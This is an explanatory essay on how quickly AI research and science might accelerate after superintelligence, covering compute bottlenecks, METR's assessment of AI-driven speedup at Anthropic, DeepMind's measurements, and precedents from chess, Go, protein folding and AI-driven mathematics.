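Computing power is the most likely limit on how much a superintelligence could speed up AI research. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and the number of tests they can run depends on their chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that this already limits the laboratories more than a shortage of researchers does. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. If ten times as much of everything would make the programme ten times faster, ten times as many researchers on the same chips would only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

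How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when more of one input is nearly useless without more of the other. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally at the start. AI then makes thinking a thousand times more plentiful, while computing power for experiments stays the same:

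| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even an unlimited number of superintelligent AI researchers could at most double the pace of research, but an elasticity of 2 would make progress far faster in the year after superintelligence.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the best attempt to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, thinking could replace computing power fairly easily, but in the other, which accounts for leading models getting bigger, it hardly could at all. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

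The two versions differ on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Forethought's main reply to the compute bottleneck is that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given size, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers. But this works only if small models remain informative. If researchers need to test their ideas on models close in size to the largest in use, and the largest models keep growing, efficiency gains go into running larger experiments rather than more of them.

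Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought adds that superhuman researchers would waste fewer experiments, because they could find bugs before starting, choose the most promising ideas, stop a run as soon as the result was clear and combine the lessons of earlier runs. However, researchers have found slower progress in small models, which suggests that some of the best ideas pay off only at large scale. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers could use up the ideas that work at the scale those chips allow and be unable to move to a larger one. Forethought acknowledges this possibility, which is one reason its final range extends well below 1.

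The number of chips is expected to keep growing. At the recent rate, the laboratories' computing power would grow about 3.3-fold over the year, even if a superintelligence did nothing to speed up chip production. Research that depended entirely on experiments would therefore keep getting faster, much as it does already.

AI could also earn money that pays for more chips, or help design and make them. Davidson and Halperin, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such feedback loops between industries can make up for diminishing returns in any one of them. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and just 5% automation elsewhere, they get a singularity within six years. That is very fast by historical standards, but the first year could still be unremarkable outside the laboratories. Much of that year's computing power would come from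 chips that companies had ordered before anyone agreed that superintelligence had arrived.

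## Has AI already begun to speed up its own development?

AI companies already use AI heavily to build their next models, so some of this feedback should be measurable before anyone agrees that superintelligence exists. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had looked for a speedup in its own research and found none it could distinguish from chance. Both findings rely partly on capability indices, which are easy to misread.

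### What a point on the index means

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why single benchmarks make poor yardsticks. AI models soon learn to ace a test, somebody writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. An index gets round this by linking many tests. Epoch AI gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, then looks for the numbers that best fit the scores the models actually got:

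expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model should score 73% when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty, 88% at 20 points above, and 95% at 30 points above. The last ten points add only seven percentage points to the score, so the index can climb steadily while benchmark scores flatten out. Easy and hard benchmarks share one scale because some models have been tested on both. But distinguishing the best models requires a constant supply of harder tests.

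The size of a point on the capability scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten would not affect a claim that progress has doubled, but stretching only the top of the scale would.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting points on Epoch's index into METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Among models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in task length. A gain of 10 points in a year goes with a fourfold increase in task length, and a gain of 20 points goes with a 16-fold increase.

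A doubled slope on such an index is an acceleration rather than a jump, because the trend line gets steeper without any single model scoring far above it.

The acceleration can appear at a different time on another scale. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6. By this measure, the pace had already doubled before the period in which METR found a doubling at Anthropic.

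### Inside Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

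Anthropic's models' scores on AECI, the company's version of Epoch's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

Most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which makes sense because the interval accounts for scatter around the trend line but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

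METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of computing power was still growing, but no faster than before. This was surprising because METR had reasoned that, with diminishing returns and so much dependence on compute, a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. AI labour is the obvious candidate, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

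That guess covers only the increase in pace. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. On this simple reading, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI may not have started the acceleration, even if it now accounts for most of it.

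METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this assessment. Its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

People were still in charge of the research. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR's view that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the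 pace could well accelerate further. A superintelligence could make those contributions, so its effect on research could be much larger than the one METR measured.

### How much of this can outsiders check?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

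Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is plausible, since METR relied on it most. But METR also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together. The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

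McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This could matter because METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Later in November, Naam was still complaining that Anthropic hadn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

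Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than METR's finding, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and rapid progress attracts investors. In August, the company reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but said it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR also reviewed that report and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

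The assessment's most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls and is its least reliable. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

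An earlier claim of a fourfold gain had already met the same objection. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares the company's present situation with one in which technical employees have no AI but can each do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. If AI really makes staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between the two. The post describes this as very unlikely.

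People also tend to report a bigger change in their speed than in the value of what they produce. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimate was 3x for speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The two can differ because people sometimes use AI to write programs they don't much need.

Even a real twelvefold gain for individuals would be compatible with METR's result. In the earlier example where thinking substitutes poorly for experiments (an elasticity of 0.5), twelve times as much thinking on the same chips raises research output by only 85%.

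Counts of code have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If each line were as good as before, coding agents would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model that Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption that quality stayed the same is a big one.

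METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact, and some growth rates at Anthropic have risen again recently.

### A flatter line at Google

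Google DeepMind published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model, in October. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that an internal company index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That is still a 30% increase. It could be chance, but it also matches the bottom of METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic. Six months is a short time to measure a slope, and a real speedup of 30% could easily go undetected. DeepMind's result is better evidence against a doubling than against any acceleration.

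The company based its overall conclusion on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, who saw no significant speedup of AI research from start to finish. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human contribution. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong. They handed 7.5% of changes entirely to an AI agent in April and 11.9% in September, but this increase in automation had no clear effect on the pace of research.

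Argon scored above the trend on DeepMind's index, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The improvement looked much larger on a public index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the firm's index, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line. But that model was more than seven months old, and Argon was only 12 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison.

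Google's leaders have sounded more excited than its report. The same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). By then Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, so he may have been describing something that happened after the October measurement.

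But he gave no figures. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he also credited investments DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier and insisted there had been no big sudden change. He had an incentive to describe progress as rapid, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and its investors were nervous. The October figures are better evidence for the period they cover.

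Anthropic and Google may also differ in how much AI helps them. A DeepMind employee told Axios (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026) that Google hadn't prioritised agentic coding, in which AI writes and tests software with little supervision, because it was rushing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. Anthropic made coding agents one of its main products. If AI's help with research depends on good coding agents, the company that invested in them first should speed up first, so both sets of measurements could be right.

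### Public models and the choice of start date

In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued against an imminent intelligence explosion, partly because he saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. This was a reasonable reading of the public evidence. Scores on Epoch's index had been rising steadily for years, and someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise the same slope, rather than the acceleration METR saw.

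At the time, there were several possible explanations for Mythos Preview's above-trend result. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that one good model might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index and had caught up. The model also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger and that Anthropic had spent an unusual amount of compute on it. Extra compute brings future progress forward, so the next models should fall back towards the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch's.

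The unreleased models helped distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimate. METR's finding on training compute also counts against a bigger model alone explaining the acceleration.

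Catching up is harder to dismiss. Suppose the leading laboratories had been gaining 13 points a year while Anthropic gained 10. If Anthropic now gains 19, its pace is 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only about 1.5 times the leaders' earlier pace. In November, after METR's report, Naam accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but argued that much of the acceleration in its public record came from catching up. This explanation gets weaker with time, because a company can't catch up any further once it reaches the front.

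The start date matters for the whole industry too. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best scores on its public index had risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as before. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely within that faster period. Comparing Anthropic's present pace with the industry's pace in 2022 and 2023 would show a much larger speedup, while using a baseline that starts in spring 2026 might show very little.

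The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out only a faster increase in training compute, so the two findings don't directly conflict. The economists' analysis also leaves open how much of the gain came from AI, as Naam acknowledges.

### Better at tests or better at research?

Naam's other argument is about what AI can do without help. In data OpenAI published on real research tasks inside the company, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam put the models' time horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks at roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, whereas Epoch's index implied about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

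With newer data, he estimated real-world horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The index implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation from benchmarks would predict.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would fall well short of explaining the whole gap. The tasks may also have changed over time. If researchers give better models harder and vaguer problems, the success rate can stay flat even as the models improve.

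These figures are evidence against the view that AI is about to take over AI research, but they are consistent with AI speeding that research up. Suppose an AI gets 80% of the tasks that take a researcher 15 minutes right, and checking its work takes three minutes. When it fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. The average task then takes the researcher three minutes plus a fifth of 15, or six minutes, so the researcher gets through such tasks two and a half times as fast. If checking takes ten minutes, the average is 13 minutes and the AI saves little time.

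Without a researcher to catch mistakes, a four-hour project made up of 16 such steps would succeed less than 3% of the time. So AI can roughly double the pace of a laboratory full of people and still be far from able to run one on its own. This is consistent with Anthropic's data, in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

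A system that failed a fifth of the time at 15-minute research tasks would clearly not be a superintelligence. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to expect superintelligence to arrive later, but a much weaker reason to expect little acceleration in the year after it does.

### What another doubling would look like

Suppose that Anthropic's index used to gain 10 points a year, and that five points still go with a doubling of task length on benchmarks:

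| Pace | Points a year | Growth in task length in a year | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 10 | ×4 | 1 |
| Now, 1.9 times as fast | 19 | ×14 | 1.9 |
| After another doubling | 38 | ×194 | 3.8 |

The slope of the line on the graph would double a second time, but the line would still have no sudden jump.

This would be hard to recognise at first. After three months the index would be just under five points above where the present pace would have taken it. That is about six months of progress at the old rate, and roughly how far ahead of schedule Mythos Preview seemed to be when people wondered whether it was a fluke. After a year the gap would be 19 points, which would be hard to miss if the benchmarks were still difficult enough to measure it.

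People inside the company would know first. The previous acceleration dates from October 2025, but ten months later Anthropic still didn't believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Outsiders didn't get METR's estimate until three months after that. If the pace doubled again soon after people agreed that superintelligence had arrived, most of the following year could pass before anyone outside the laboratories had good evidence of it.

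## What happened in fields where machines already surpassed the best people?

Machines surpassed the best people in several narrow fields some time ago, and the record of what happened next is public, unlike most of the laboratories' data. These fields are an imperfect guide to whether progress would accelerate after superintelligence. For instance, a chess program can't design a better chess program, so chess has no equivalent of recursive self-improvement.

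### Chess after 1997

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. If passing the best human made chess programs improve faster, their ratings should show it. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs that run on ordinary computers, and these are the approximate ratings of the leading one:

| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points gained per year |
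|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1997 | 1,630 | 2,420 | 61 |
| 1997 to 1998 | 2,420 | 2,460 | 40 |
| 1997 to 2007 | 2,420 | 2,940 | 52 |

Chess programs' ratings didn't climb faster after the match. AI Impacts looked for jumps in these ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten years of progress. The most notable, in 2008, equaled about four years. These ratings include the effect of faster computers. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public data on discoveries, reports that on fixed hardware the chess program Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration.

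This shouldn't be surprising, because programmers who wanted another 50 rating points faced the same sort of work just below Kasparov's level as just above it, even though that level mattered a great deal to people.

Deep Blue also had little direct effect in the following year because IBM retired it after the match. Ordinary players had to wait until the programs they could buy were that good. One of these, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, nine years after Kasparov's defeat.

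### Go after 2016

Progress in Go did jump suddenly, but this happened before people recognised that machines were better. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one dan (a step on the game's ranking scale) a year, and thought that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

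After that match AlphaGo kept improving at about its previous speed. DeepMind gave a rating of 3,144 to the version that beat the European champion in October 2015, 3,739 to the one that beat Lee five months later, and 4,858 to the one that beat leading professionals online around New Year 2017. That works out at 119 points a month before the Lee match and 112 a month after it. (DeepMind's ratings rely heavily on games between its own programs, which can exaggerate the gaps.)

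Professional Go players began to play better and more inventively. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three colleagues used a modern Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by how it affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. The yearly median score stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015, and was above 0.7 from 2018. The share of games that included a novel strategy rose from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018.

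Professional play had barely improved in 65 years and then improved sharply within about three, though not immediately after AlphaGo's victory over Lee. Related work by Shin and others suggests that players learned little from watching the machine's moves, and improved once they had programs that showed how the AI evaluated alternative moves. Free programs that did this, such as Leela Zero, appeared in late 2017. Someone who checked the quality of human Go a year after that match could easily have concluded that AI had made no difference.

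### Protein structures after AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In the contest that tests computer predictions, the best scores on the hardest proteins had stayed around 40 out of 100 before DeepMind entered. Its first AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in November 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all the proteins was 92.4, and a score of about 90 is considered comparable to an experimental result.

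Experimenters had put about 170,000 protein structures into the public archive over half a century. DeepMind had published more than 350,000 predicted structures by July 2021 and over 200 million a year later.

Meanwhile, experimenters went on adding roughly 12,000 to 15,000 structures a year, much as before. An Innovation Growth Lab analysis linked AlphaFold 2 to a rise of more than 40% in the new structures its users submit. That may be a real benefit, although the most productive groups may also have adopted it soonest. Drug discovery had some striking successes too. Scientists at Insilico Medicine used a predicted structure to find a molecule that binds to a liver cancer target within 30 days, after making only seven compounds, though such a molecule is still far from being a medicine. American regulators approved 53 new drugs in 2020 and 50 in 2024. Nearly all of those were in development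 before AlphaFold 2 existed, so the figures don't measure what it will eventually contribute, but they do show that nothing visible reached patients in the first few years.

AlphaFold's leap depended on a backlog, so it couldn't be repeated. Biologists had already read the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins whose shapes nobody knew. Once the program could predict shapes well, it could work through nearly all of them in less than two years.

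### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case so far for visible acceleration. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to the Mathematical Olympiad results of July 2025, though those problems had known answers. That December, the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would attempt thousands of conjectures in the next few years and solve many of them, and the first attempt on that scale came ten months later.

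In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent a weekend working with Claude and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Three days later Anthropic released Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since 1979. It is an algebraic version of the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

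Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how fast mathematics was moving. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which control how prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one central line. Before October, mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros in any full strip beside the line. One of OpenAI's manuscripts ruled them out in a quarter of the area in question, a result that *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls unprecedented. Alpöge and Claude settled the rest six weeks later. Tao had said in October not to expect a proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

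djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. In the six months to early December, 32 did. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Those 34 years therefore brought at most 31 solutions, or fewer than one a year. The past six months brought 32, a rate of 64 a year, which is at least 70 times the old average and 16 times the old record. At the old average rate, 32 solutions would have taken at least 35 years, which makes this a large jump by AI Impacts' measure. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI does more than find counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through enough cases.

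### What the count leaves out

Mathematicians may mention a problem often because it is easy to state or because many other results depend on it, so the most discussed problems aren't always the most important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses language models to compare pairs of problems and judge which matters more. Leech and colleagues report that the October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. Two quite different lists therefore show a leap, although AI judgments of importance are hardly neutral either.

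The leap also reflects a huge rise in effort. OpenAI's model tried 4,000 famous open problems in a few weeks, which no group of people had ever done. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The count therefore measures spending as well as ability, but the leap is still real, because AI labour that you can buy in bulk is part of what people mean by an acceleration.

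People had also done some of the groundwork. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. If AI is finishing many arguments that people had nearly completed, progress should slow once those run out.

This count can't keep rising for long, however capable AI becomes, because only 68 of the 100 problems are left. At the current pace AI would finish them in about 13 months, though the remaining ones are presumably harder. The year after agreed superintelligence could therefore look slower on this measure because AI solved so many of the problems the year before. As with proteins, part of the leap came from clearing a backlog, and to sustain it somebody has to keep finding questions worth answering.

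Many mathematicians object to counting solved problems at all. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Tao said of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the laboratories might shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed.

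They have a point, but it applies to some results much more than others. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney gave two contrasting examples, according to the Greek news site ot.gr's summary of a Guardian report. Mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later AI made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, grids of plus and minus ones with a special pattern, but nobody could tell how. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that within a week people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture.

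People now take longer to read proofs than machines take to produce them. In late November OpenAI released a long paper on how quickly computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика* reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed while reading it what appears to be a major result about the minimum size of circuits, on a question open since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced the result, and Zamir said it wasn't clear that anyone at the company had noticed it.

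### Who can see the difference?

More than 300 mathematicians came to a hastily arranged meeting at the Royal Society in late October, and another 700 joined online. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wept when OpenAI published its October papers, because they solved many of the problems he was working on. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in the AI's solutions to two unrelated problems.

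Mathematicians' daily work has changed too. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London described getting through weeks of routine work in a day. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with open conjectures, in case bots collect them, and that others publish too early for fear that AI will get there first. So far, Altman's idea that wonders quickly become routine doesn't describe this very well.

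Scientists in other fields have much less to notice. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some to become useful once people understood the ideas and could build on them.

Matrix multiplication is a good example because AI systems spend most of their computing time on it. A number called the exponent describes how the work grows as the matrices get larger. Between 2010 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known value by 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, an improvement about fifty times as large, and its November paper shows that no method can go lower. But the exponent describes how the work grows for extremely large matrices, and Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

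The public sees the change mostly in headlines. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says the breakthroughs don't currently matter to its readers' lives at all. However, people without any training can now take part. Over Thanksgiving weekend, volunteers connected their AI agents to a website that an 18-year-old student had built in three nights, and the site soon listed 2,616 open problems as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* says that number is too generous, because many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and in some cases the AI had proved a claim that somebody had written down incorrectly.

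### Cheap checking

Protein prediction and mathematics advanced quickly because AI could produce answers without building or growing anything. In mathematics, a computer can often check the answers too. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. No person could read that much in a year, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean community certifying it the following day. More than two months after its release, the Navier–Stokes proof had still not won the same confidence from mathematicians, according to Globes' summary of a BBC report.

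Cheap checking matters so much because it makes failure affordable. OpenAI's model got somewhere on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. Suppose that an AI is right one time in eleven, and that you have to check every attempt to find out which one is right. Each correct answer then costs:

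| | Checking costs $10 | Checking costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt costs $500 | $5,600 | $1.1 million |
| Attempt costs $50 | $660 | $1.1 million |

Making the AI ten times cheaper makes answers almost ten times cheaper when checking is cheap, but makes practically no difference when every check is an expensive experiment. A superintelligence would also be right more often, which would help greatly in the right-hand column. But even if it were never wrong, anyone who needed confirmation would still pay $100,000 for each answer.

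Computer security fits this pattern, because a program that tries to exploit a flaw can quickly confirm that the flaw is real. The August survey of discoveries found that public reports of flaws in OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Here too the effect weakened further from the computer. Across all software, the number of published flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10%. (Attacks can come to light long after a flaw does, so that gap may narrow.)

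Easy checking isn't enough by itself to speed up progress, though. The same survey looked at seven long-running efforts to make computer methods more efficient, all fairly easy to score, and as of August it found no clear acceleration in any of them. In one, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total. This counts against Patel's comparison between AI research and mathematics, since the contest is itself small-scale AI research.

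There are several possible explanations. Companies may keep their best methods secret, or may have spent less on these problems than on famous conjectures. Some methods may have little room left for improvement. It may also have been too early to tell, since OpenAI's model broke the record for one of the seven, the matrix exponent, two months later.

All of this evidence is also biased toward fields where answers are easy to check, because discoveries are easiest to count there. Those are also the fields where AI should help most. Nobody has a comparable count for history, ecology or most of chemistry. If those fields are moving slowly, the available figures will exaggerate the acceleration of science as a whole.

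The mathematical precedent is not a good guide to physics, where theories have to be tested by experiment. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity after using about 400 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Altman praised Chandrasekaran's persistence, while the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. A computer could check the algebra in such a paper, but not whether gravity behaves that way. A superintelligence could quickly write many rival theories, but physicists would still need an experiment to choose between those that fit everything already known.

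## How soon would medicine, laboratories and factories move faster?

Waiting for experiments is one of several limits that more intelligence can't simply remove. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five kinds in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Work in the outside world takes time, since cells take days to grow and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. An AI would have to respect people's laws and habits. Finally, physics sets absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

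Amodei expects these limits to matter most at the beginning. Over time, AI could get around many of them, perhaps by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test, but it would have the least time to do this in the first year.

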